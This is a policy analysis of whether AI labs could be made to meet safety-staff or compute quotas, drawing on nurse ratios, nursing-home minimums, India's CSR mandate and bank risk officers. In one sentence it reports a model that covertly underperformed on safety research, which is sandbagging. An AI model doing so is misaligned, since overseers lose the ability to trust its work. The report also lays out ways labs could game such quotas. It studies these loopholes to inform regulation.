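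Queensland chose which hospitals the ratios covered, so those hospitals may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also has only two years of data, so it can't show whether the two groups were already diverging, which Raja could check. The department responsible for the policy also commissioned the research, as Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios* confirms, so the government had an interest in the result.

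The strongest reason to believe the result is that outcomes improved as staffing did, with the odds of death falling by 7% for each patient taken off a nurse's workload. Queensland's results for deaths don't necessarily contradict California's, because Raja counted only heart-attack patients in California, while McHugh and colleagues included all kinds of medical and surgical patients in Queensland.

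### Nursing homes and the cheapest worker who counts

Many American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. The states differ over whose hours count, and the difference matters a great deal.

Minimum staffing rules for nursing homes in California and Ohio counted all direct-care staff alike, whether professional nurses or aides. Chen and Grabowski (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, found that total nursing hours rose by 5%, but aides made up more of the nursing staff than before. Homes also cut support staff, whom the rules did not cover. Despite this weaker mix of staff, inspectors cited fewer severe deficiencies, and residents did better on some conditions that need intensive nursing.

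*Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, a national study covering 1996 to 2005, found that where states required an extra half hour of licensed nursing per resident per day, the quality of care rose by 25%, mainly because the worst homes improved. Requirements for direct care in general had no significant effect, perhaps because homes met them with cheaper and less skilled workers. Chen and Grabowski did find an improvement under general minimums, but the two studies covered different states and measured quality differently, which may explain the conflict. In both cases, homes seem to have met loosely worded rules by using the cheapest workers allowed.

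Homes required to employ licensed nurses still saved money on other staff. Bowblis and Hyer, in *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, followed homes from 1999 to 2004 and found that they had fewer housekeeping, food-service and activities staff when either kind of minimum rose. If nurses and aides took over some of that work, part of the added nursing time went to cleaning and serving meals.

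*Implementation of national staffing standards in two South African long-term care facilities* (2026) gives a small example of how a total can hide this kind of shift. The law required 16 staff at one home, which had 22, and 24 at the other, which had 37. The surplus was in caregivers, and the number of nurses was low.

A minimum can also lead better-staffed employers to cut back. Park and Stearns (2009), and Bowblis in later work, found that after a state introduced or raised a minimum, staffing at most nursing homes converged on a level slightly above it, so a minimum meant to raise staffing at the worst homes became the usual standard.

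The largest recent study, by Rachel Werner and colleagues, covered nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Half of these states had no staffing minimum at any point in that period and served as the comparison group. According to Penn LDI, the health-economics institute that Werner directs at the University of Pennsylvania, staffing rose under the mandates without an increase in closures. Homes spent about $273,000 more a year on labor, while their net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000.

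Nobody has explained the extra revenue. Werner called it a bit of a mystery and suggested that states may have raised their payments or that homes may have taken in more residents with better-paying insurance. Most of the new staff were again practical nurses (the name most states use for vocational nurses) and aides, not registered nurses. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, pointed out that the researchers had not examined whether homes cut other departments, such as housekeeping. That point is fair given what Bowblis and Hyer found, though nursing homes have an interest in the question and Werner had publicly opposed repealing a federal minimum.

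### The federal minimum that never took effect

In May 2024, the federal government adopted a national staffing minimum for nursing homes. It required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, with a registered nurse on site at all times. The separate minimums for registered nurses and aides would have made it harder for homes to replace one with the other.

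The rule lasted less than two years. Federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down its main provisions in 2025, and in July of that year Congress barred the government from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services then withdrew them through its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which took effect in February 2026 and restored an older requirement for a registered nurse on site eight hours a day.

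CMS had come to see the numbers as too uniform because they made no allowance for how sick a home's residents were or how many nurses lived nearby. The agency feared that rural and tribal homes would close. Werner's findings are evidence against that fear, but only to the extent that the state minimums were as demanding as the federal one. Her team had projected that the federal minimum would save about 13,000 lives a year, but nobody will be able to check that estimate against results.

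The Texas court ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. An AI regulator could face the same objection if it based a staffing ratio on a general clause about human oversight, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act. Congress would be safer writing the ratio, or explicit permission to set one, into the law.

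Illinois gave nursing homes higher Medicaid payments if they had more staff, rather than requiring them to have more. *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026) reports modest improvements in some aspects of residents' health. Such payments are more likely than mandates to survive in court and in Congress, but a home that doesn't want the money can ignore them, as a lab could ignore a tax credit for safety research.

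### Ratios for safety staff in China

Nurse ratios are an imperfect model for AI, because nurses provide the service that hospitals sell. China, by contrast, has required companies to employ a minimum number of people whose job is safety. Under a 2010 notice from its work-safety regulator, full-time safety managers must make up at least 2% of employees at companies that handle hazardous chemicals. A company with fewer than 50 employees needs at least one. The managers must have at least a vocational qualification in chemical engineering or safety management and two years' experience in chemical production.

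This is a safety staffing ratio with a 2% minimum. The four leading AI labs would meet it as a group, based on the rough estimate that 3.4% of their staff work on safety. xAI's reported two or three safety staff would be enough only for a company of 150 people or fewer.

The notice did not settle who counts as a safety manager. China's general regulation on safety training defines the term more broadly, covering the executive in charge of safety and, at some companies, part-time staff. A chemical company could easily have more safety managers under that regulation than under the 2% rule.

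*Measures for Safety Departments and Full-Time Safety Managers in Construction Companies* (2008) requires construction companies to set up an independent safety department that reports to the head of the company, and to employ safety managers who have passed a government assessment. The managers must plan inspections, supervise safety spending on building sites and take part in expert reviews of plans for especially dangerous work, which in effect gives them a role in some decisions.

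Officials don't seem to have assumed that companies were complying. In a later campaign, Shanxi province's emergency management department told chemical companies to check the number, education and experience of their safety managers, post by post, and to draw up a plan to fix any gaps.

None of these documents compares accidents before and after the rules. They show that a government can set a staffing ratio for safety staff and specify their training and duties, but not that the ratio prevents accidents. The studies that measure effects all concern nurses and care workers.

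### What carries over to AI labs

California's hospitals ignored staffing plans they had written themselves but hired nurses under a fixed ratio, which is encouraging for a staffing ratio in AI labs. A lab that fell short would probably hire too, especially if its employees could report it, but the hiring might take years. When California passed its law, about one in five registered nursing jobs at its hospitals was vacant. The ratios took effect more than four years later, and in the meantime the state and its colleges added nursing programs. AI safety is a much smaller field, so a 10% minimum would probably take longer to fill.

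A law could raise the required number of safety staff in steps, as California did for nurses, but many of the new hires would still be beginners. If safety researchers take as long as nurses to become useful in a new workplace, the benefits would arrive about three years after the rule, and by then a lab would have released several generations of models.

A ratio would also make growth slightly more expensive. Under a 10% minimum, a lab would have to hire one safety researcher for every nine other employees. California's hospitals responded to the higher cost of staffing each bed by having fewer beds, and a lab might respond by hiring fewer engineers. People who want AI development to slow down would count that as a benefit, though the effect would shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

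Other parts of the nursing evidence apply poorly to AI labs. The extra 58 minutes in California went directly to patients, while an extra hour of safety research may end in a memo that nobody acts on. Hospitals resisted the cost of nurses but had no reason to resist their work, whereas an AI lab may have reasons to resist both the cost of its safety staff and their conclusions.

Nurse ratios also compare the number of nurses with the number of patients, which limits each nurse's workload, whereas a safety staffing ratio compares safety staff with their colleagues. If a lab releases twice as many models with the same workforce, its ratio stays the same, but its evaluators have half as much time for each model. The nearest equivalent to a nurse ratio would be a minimum number of evaluator days per release. The twenty business days that the EU Code's drafters recommended are closer to that than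 a staffing ratio is.

The effects of a staffing rule would be harder to measure in AI labs than in hospitals. McHugh and colleagues could detect an 11% fall in the odds of death because they had records of hundreds of thousands of patients, many of whom died. The disasters that worry AI safety researchers most are too rare for such a comparison. Researchers could count smaller failures, such as successful attempts to break a model's safeguards, but a rule that reduced those might not reduce the worst risks.

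Licensing may be the hardest feature of nurse staffing rules to copy in AI labs. California's law capped vocational nurses at half of the required hours, and other state rules listed the tasks each kind of nurse could perform, which made it hard to substitute untrained workers. Hospitals still shifted toward cheaper nurses, and some moved registered nurses from management into clinical posts on paper, according to research by Munnich that Raja cites. AI safety has no license, required exam or legal list of tasks. Lawmakers could require a relevant degree and some years of experience, as China does for chemical plants, but many engineers who build more powerful models would meet both requirements.

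## How an AI lab could meet the number without doing more safety work

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, and 170 of them (3.4%) work on safety, the same share as the rough estimate for the four leading labs. A new law sets the minimum at 10% of all staff.

The lab has 170 safety staff among its 5,000 employees and needs to reach 10%. It can hire 367 more safety staff, which makes 537 out of 5,367. It can instead relabel 330 of its existing employees as safety staff, which makes 500 out of 5,000. Or it can move 3,300 other employees to outside contractors, which makes 170 out of 1,700.

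| Route | Safety staff | Total staff | Share | New safety hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 170 | 5,000 | 3.4% | – |
| Hire | 537 | 5,367 | 10% | 367 |
| Relabel | 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Move staff to contractors | 170 | 1,700 | 10% | 0 |

Relabeling and outsourcing need not add any safety work. The relabeled employees can keep their old tasks and managers, and the contractors can keep building the same models. Hiring does bring in 367 people, but the lab could recruit new graduates to answer customers' questions about safety settings and never give them access to an unreleased model.

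A lab is more likely to combine relabeling with some outsourcing than to outsource two thirds of its workforce, which few would do to satisfy a regulator. Suppose the lab starts with 170 safety staff out of 5,000, relabels another 200 people whose jobs have something to do with safety, and outsources 1,000 support jobs. It then has 370 safety staff out of 4,000 and can reach 10% by hiring 34 people instead of 367.

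Lawmakers could block the outsourcing by counting everyone who works for the lab, including people employed by other companies, in full-time equivalents. But labs also pay outside workers to write and grade training examples, sometimes for a few weeks, so the required number of safety staff would rise and fall with the lab's purchases of training data. If the law counted only research staff, outsourcing salespeople wouldn't lower the requirement, but the lab could still lower it by reclassifying some researchers as product engineers.

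It is harder to stop a lab from meeting the number with cheap hires. Nursing homes met loosely worded staffing minimums by hiring aides, and a lab could do much the same with junior staff. One remedy is to set a minimum share of pay instead of headcount, so that a graduate earning a fifth of a senior researcher's salary counts a fifth as much. The lab might respond by relabeling a few of its best-paid researchers as safety staff, which makes the definition of safety work even more important.

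### What counts as safety work

A lab of 5,000 could probably find 330 people to relabel as safety staff without lying about what they do, because so much work serves both safety and the product. In a common kind of alignment training, people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to explain how to make a bomb and also better at following a customer's instructions. Content moderators protect users from abuse and the company from scandal. Security engineers stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, which is also the company's most valuable trade secret. An engineer who stops an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) from deleting a customer's files prevents harm and probably keeps the company from losing a sale.

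A broad legal definition of safety work would make it easy for a lab to relabel existing staff. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* lists the eight areas of research covered by the tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. They include alignment and security, but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". Under a staffing rule with the same list, the lab could count many of its privacy engineers and some of the people who design its chat interface. A broad definition does less damage in a tax credit, because a company has to increase its spending to claim the money, whereas a lab could meet a staffing quota on the first day with people it already employs.

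*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on AI safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing. The paper proposed defining safety research more clearly, as work on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general improvements in capability.

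That definition works better for judging a research field than for counting safety staff. A correlation across models can show that a benchmark is a poor measure of safety, but it can't establish whether a particular engineer spent a given month on safety. The definition could also exclude useful work, since making a model better at noticing dangerous requests is worthwhile even if more capable models are better at it.

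By late 2026 the argument had moved from benchmarks to limits on what labs may do. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition that would still work if companies adjusted or reframed their activities to get around it. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would achieve this, but they chose a narrower definition so that labs could still use their remaining computing power for safety. They would still rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else.

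A staffing law could borrow this approach and exclude anyone whose work also improves the product. This would make relabeling much harder. If half of the example lab's 170 safety staff do alignment training on models that customers use, only 85 would count, and the lab would have to hire 462 people instead of 367. But the rule would also reward the lab for moving people from models the public uses to research with no commercial value, and some of the most useful safety work is surely on the models in use.

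A milder remedy is to count only people who spend most of their time on tasks named in the law. This would require the lab to keep time records and researchers to fill them in. The list of tasks would also go out of date. For example, few lawmakers writing one in 2022 would have included monitoring AI agents that work in teams.

Outsiders can read a lab's published research, so it might be an alternative to job titles as a measure of safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work had been rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety.

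Those trends deserve little weight. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and the model had access only to titles. The count also seems to omit the separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Above all, labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety may make up a far larger share of their publications than of their work. If a law used publications as proof of safety work, a lab could raise its score by splitting each paper into three.

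### When the minimum becomes the target

Labs that already exceed a minimum could cut back toward it, as better-staffed nursing homes did. India set a similar minimum for corporate giving on a large scale. Its Companies Act of 2013 required companies above a certain size to spend 2% of their average profits on social causes. A company qualified with 50 million rupees in profit, 5 billion in net worth or 10 billion in sales, according to Columbia Business School. Each company's board had to form a committee to plan the spending and explain any shortfall, according to Oxford Law Blogs. The rule first applied to the fiscal year that ended in March 2015.

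Using hand-collected data on a group of large firms, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) found in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* that firms that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, while those that had been spending more than 2% cut it. Research summarized by Columbia Business School also found that after the law took effect, companies that had already chosen to spend heavily cut back and spent more on advertising instead, perhaps because generosity no longer set them apart once the law required it of everyone.

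*How a mandate shrunk India Inc's voluntary philanthropy*, from the Indian School of Business, suggests some more mundane reasons for the decline. Firms may have run out of worthwhile projects, the rules made each project more expensive to approve, and it was a nuisance to separate the compulsory 2% from anything above it. The number itself may also have influenced firms through anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first figure one sees. Desai, Pingali and Tripathy (2015) designed experiments around this idea in *Is 2% the Solution?*. A board that had never asked how much to give might settle on 2%.

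Some of the most generous companies cut back, but the Indian law still seems to have done some good. *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022) reports that total declared spending rose substantially and that most firms which had previously spent nothing began to spend real amounts. Firms could have produced some of that rise by relabeling existing expenses, so the researchers also compared similar districts that received different amounts of the money. They found that every million rupees spent on education led to 138 additional student-years of school enrollment.

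The effect on AI labs would depend on where lawmakers set the minimum. If the 3.4% estimate is roughly right, a 10% minimum would leave few large labs with safety staff above the minimum to cut. A 3% minimum would be easier to pass but much riskier, because the lab with the largest safety team could shrink it and still advertise its compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about making AI companies compete on safety. A low minimum would weaken that competition, since every lab could say it meets the same legal standard.

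The usual remedy is to require a lab to meet the legal minimum or its own recent share, whichever is higher. This rule would have caught the Indian firms that cut their spending, but it would also make managers reluctant to add people. If the example lab added 100 testers for one risky release, it would have to keep the higher ratio afterward. Using the lab's average share over several years would reduce this problem but also give the lab longer to cut its team unnoticed.

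Size thresholds create another loophole. India Water Portal's *Innovation in the face of CSR compliance* describes research finding that Indian firms near the profit threshold for CSR requirements manipulated their reported profits to stay just below it. An AI lab could split its product business from its research company, or keep some staff in a subsidiary. A law could treat all companies under common ownership as one, but Google DeepMind's parent is many times its size, and a 10% minimum for all of Google would require an absurd number of safety researchers.

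### Where the people would come from

Even a lab that wanted to comply in earnest would have trouble finding 367 qualified people, the equivalent of about 60% of the world's technical AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 people in technical AI safety and another 500 in areas such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 in technical safety and 100 in the other areas.

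The count is probably too low. Readers pointed out that it missed dozens of organizations, and it leaves out people who split their time between safety and other AI research. AI safety research fellowships may also train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Labs filling a large quota might therefore find enough talented beginners but too few experienced people to supervise them.

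The experienced safety researchers who are easiest to hire already do this work elsewhere. If the example lab recruits 100 of them from universities, independent evaluators and government institutes, its ratio rises by about two percentage points, but the total number of safety researchers doesn't increase. The public may even lose some protection, because people who used to check the lab from outside now work for it.

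Demand for outside evaluators was already growing by late 2026. Amodei proposed that every leading lab give a team of independent evaluators, from groups such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The bills in Congress would also need government staff to evaluate models. A staffing ratio would make labs compete with these organizations for the same people, and a public institute can rarely match a lab's salaries.

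Lawmakers could let a lab meet part of its quota by paying for researchers at independent organizations. In our example, the lab might hire 200 people and fund the rest elsewhere. This would increase the number of outside evaluators, but they would depend on funding from the companies they evaluate. They would depend on those companies less if labs paid into a common fund and a public body chose the recipients. But that would turn part of the staffing rule into a tax, which is likely to face more opposition in Congress.

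### When AI does more of the research

Headcount is a good measure of a lab's work only if people do that work, which was becoming less true in 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. In September it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research, rather than helping a person who makes them.

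METR's outside analysis in November found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A staffing ratio doesn't measure development speed, even though faster development leaves safety staff less time to check each model.

The ratio could even improve as the lab became less safe. Suppose our lab never outsources anyone, but over a few years AI agents replace 3,300 of its engineers, salespeople and support staff. Its 170 safety staff are now 10% of its 1,700 people, so it meets the minimum, even if it has thousands of agents making its models more capable and only a handful checking them. The arithmetic is the same as for the contractors, but the lab didn't have to set out to evade the rule.

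A law could count AI agents as staff, but nobody has a sensible unit for them, since one agent can start dozens of others and close them down a minute later. A lab could also fill its quota with agents that do worse safety work than they are capable of. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research than on comparable capabilities research.

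### Computing power as the measure

Measuring computing power instead of staff solves some of these problems, because agents and human researchers both need it to run experiments. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But OpenAI's attempt to promise a share of its computing power to safety shows that the effect of such a commitment depends heavily on its wording.

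In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to put 20% of the computing power it had secured by then into the effort over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Executives gave it much less in their quarterly budgets and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

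One of Kahn's sources said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. The promise also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If its supply doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI later said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not only that team, and that it was still keeping it, which outsiders could not disprove without an agreed definition.

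A law could fix the period and recalculate the share every quarter from the lab's current total, but it would still have to define what the total includes. For example, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety research was a smaller share of everything Anthropic ran. The estimate also covers only one week and relies on the company's own classification, although Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will verify such figures.

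The accounts of a hypothetical lab in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) show how the choice of total changes the share a lab can report. The lab spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 4% on other research and 4% on software that watches for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research counts as safety work, the lab could report 4% of all computing power or about 6% of research computing power. If the misuse monitoring counts too, it could report 8% of all computing power. All three figures are accurate, but the lab would fail a 5% minimum if the law used the first and pass if it used either of the others.

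Dean and Larsen propose producing such accounts by having a lab record every job its chips run, including the hours used, the person responsible and the code or data involved. Software and people would sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else, counting any job that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. Relabeling capabilities work would be riskier because the lab couldn't know in advance which projects it would have to describe.

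Just as a lab could get around a staffing ratio by relabeling employees or moving them to contractors, it could get around a rule on computing power by misclassifying capabilities research or running some of it on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen warn that both could happen without anyone deliberately deceiving the public. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to get around the rules. That might be accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research had fallen from 66% of a lab's computing power to 20%, the change they illustrate. But if the error is in percentage points, it is as large as a small lab-wide minimum for safety, so a lab could appear to meet such a minimum through error alone.

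Computing power is also a poor measure of work that uses little of it. Westover and Sheffield treat such work as negligible, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow down AI development. But it includes a good deal of safety work, such as reading the records of what a model did or persuading a product team to delay a launch. A lab could also meet a computing minimum by running very large safety experiments that nobody had time to interpret.

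Requiring both a minimum staff and a minimum share of computing power would prevent the most obvious forms of evasion. The law could also let the safety staff decide how to use their share, so that executives couldn't refuse their requests for computing power, as OpenAI's did. Some chips would then sit idle while the safety team planned its next experiment, even if engineers elsewhere in the lab were waiting to use them. Because idle chips are expensive, executives would have a reason to want a head of safety who would let other teams use them.

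## What happened when banks had to appoint risk officers

AI lab executives who would like an accommodating head of safety are in much the same position as bank executives who must by law employ a risk officer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the 2007–2008 financial crisis, required every publicly traded bank with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of board members who oversee how the bank manages risk. The Federal Reserve's rules for carrying out the Act, finalized in March 2014, also required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive in charge of risk management. The Act itself did not mention CROs.

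The rules required the risk committee to meet at least quarterly, with a chair from outside management and at least one member experienced in managing risk. The chief risk officer had to know how to evaluate a bank's risks and report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for risk committees to $50 billion.

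Dodd-Frank set no minimum number of risk staff, so a bank could comply with one executive and a few directors. But it is a good test of whether requiring firms to put someone in charge of risk can reduce it. Researchers can also measure the effect more easily than in an AI lab, because a bank's daily share price reflects how risky investors think the bank is.

### Banks that had to add the offices

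*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Its main measure of risk is volatility, or how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. It also uses tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

Most large banks already had the required offices when Congress passed the law. The researchers compared how much risk changed at those banks and at the banks that had to add an office. This comparison should cancel out the effects of the financial crisis ending and of the other new rules in Dodd-Frank. Raja used the same method to study nurse ratios in California.

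| Office | Banks | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee | 38 that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Risk committee | 14 that had to add one | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |
| CRO | 19 that already had one | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| CRO | 4 that had to add one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

Risk fell in every group as the crisis passed. It fell slightly less at the banks that had just added the new offices, when it should have fallen more if the offices helped. These differences are small enough to be chance. After the researchers adjusted for size, profits, loans and other factors, adding a risk committee still had no detectable effect on volatility. Adding a CRO seemed to raise volatility by 0.4 percentage points, or about 23% of the median bank's level.

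The 23% increase is based on only four banks, and it disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Banks that already had a CRO had become riskier during the crisis than those four, so their risk had more room to fall afterward. That alone could make the four look worse by comparison.

The second method used the law's size threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like a bank with $10.1 billion, but only the larger one had to have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, a graph of risk against bank size should show a sudden drop at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for one among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, excluding banks under $10 billion once they had voluntarily set up a committee. They found no drop, but they had only about 70 annual observations and could easily have missed a modest effect. They couldn't run this test for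 CROs because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of their tests with five measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that the required offices were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. Chance alone would produce a few favorable results among 120 tests, so the 3% is no evidence that the mandate worked. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but many of the tests reused the same few banks, so their results are not independent.

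The most favorable result in the 2019 paper was that, in some versions of the comparison, the estimated chance of a bank defaulting within a year fell further at banks that had to add a risk committee. The estimate showed no drop at the $10 billion threshold.

Both methods test only whether a bank had the office and do not measure how it worked. The researchers counted any executive with "risk" in the job title as a CRO, and they could not tell from public filings whether that person reported to the chief executive in practice. The comparison could also hide a benefit of the law, because banks that already had a weak committee may have strengthened it to satisfy the new rules, and the method would subtract that improvement from the law's estimated effect.

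The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but its use grew no faster at banks that had to add risk offices than at banks that already had them.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks may have filled the posts without giving anyone power, which would be decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. Or closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less of it and others to conclude that they had been too cautious, leaving average risk unchanged. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a 2023 summary from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, adds the more innocent explanation that the banks with most to gain from these offices had already created them.

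### How a risk officer could add risk

Sociologists have found signs that chief risk officers (CROs) made banks riskier in the years before Dodd-Frank. No law specifically required banks to appoint CROs then, but they were under some pressure to do so. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting fraud at Enron, required large companies to manage risk better and deal with fraud. Chief executives promoted risk experts to show that they were complying, according to the American Sociological Association's announcement of the research on Newswise.

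In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of a bond or a currency. Banks with a chief risk officer used the riskiest kinds substantially more, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. These were options and swaps that banks traded privately, and credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults. Banks with a chief risk officer did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

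Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that risk managers had their own agenda. They had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed remote. To show that they were still useful, they began to promise higher profits instead of smaller losses. Their new goal was to maximize "risk-adjusted returns", or profit relative to the risk taken. By that standard, a bank that stayed well inside its risk limits was giving up profit, and the new derivatives were a convenient way to move closer to those limits.

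In a 2015 talk described in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate*, Dobbin said that compliance specialists usually exaggerate the danger of government punishment, because fear of it makes their departments grow. Chief risk officers, by contrast, could offer their employers both legal cover and higher returns.

The contrast between new and old derivatives is the best evidence for this explanation. If banks with CROs had just been trading more of everything, their use of futures and forwards should have grown too. But a bank that was already planning to buy complicated derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO first, which would produce much the same pattern in its holdings.

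The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* describes two ways this might happen. A person may feel that the good deed entitles them to do something they know is bad. Or the good deed may act as a credential that makes the second act seem innocent. *Licensing via Credentials* gives the example of restaurants that were more likely to turn away a Black couple for breaking the dress code if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason, presumably because the earlier refusal made the later one look fair.

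Pernell and colleagues apply this idea to whole organizations. They suggest that when a bank appointed a CRO, the managers of its trading desks felt that somebody was taking care of risk and watched their own behavior less closely. The idea fits banks imperfectly, because the restaurant's staff had earned their own credential, whereas at a bank the chief executive appointed the CRO and the traders took the risks. The traders may simply have decided that catching problems was now someone else's job, a common workplace problem that doesn't require moral psychology to explain.

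A bank's records of its holdings can't show whether the CRO encouraged the traders or the traders stopped being careful, because the holdings would look the same either way. A direct test of licensing would track how often trading desks checked or refused their own deals before and after a CRO arrived.

Both mechanisms could also affect an AI lab. If its safety department tripled in size, engineers who used to test their own models for dangerous behavior might leave the testing to the new staff, and the lab could do little more checking than before. A legal minimum might make this worse, since engineers would know that the lab officially had enough safety staff. The safety staff could also change as risk managers did in the 1990s, and start to see their job as helping the lab release as much as its safety policy allows. Palermo and colleagues saw a similar shift in British finance.

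Canada gives reason to doubt that either mechanism is inevitable. Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but got into far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell has asked whether Canadian risk officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. She told the University of Toronto that even American CROs had largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crisis. Consistent with this, Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant rise in derivatives trading at the four banks that had to add a CRO.

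### Risk officers with power

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy run from London. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that the bank had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer at the time. One loss proves little, but it shows that a bank can have both and still make a bad trade.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure how much power the people in these offices had. They studied 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded:

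- whether the bank had a CRO or someone in an equivalent job
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

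They combined the six items into a risk management index, using a statistical method that weights them so that the index captures as much of the difference between banks as possible. A bank scores higher when its CRO is senior and highly paid, and when its risk committee has financial experience and meets often.

The index captures differences that an organization chart wouldn't show. Banks had a CRO in 81% of the annual records, but the CRO was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21%. By 2008 every bank in the study had a CRO under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, so any differences in the index came from the officer's standing and the quality of the committee. The pay figures are partly guesswork because companies disclose pay only for their top five executives, and the researchers assumed that any other CRO earned slightly less than the fifth.

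Banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk the following year. On the worst 5% of trading days, the average bank's shares lost 4.7%. Tail risk was 5.4% lower at banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the risk management index, roughly the gap between an average bank and a fairly strong one. That would reduce the loss to about 4.4%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the same increase in the index was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk, or a loss of about 4.1%.

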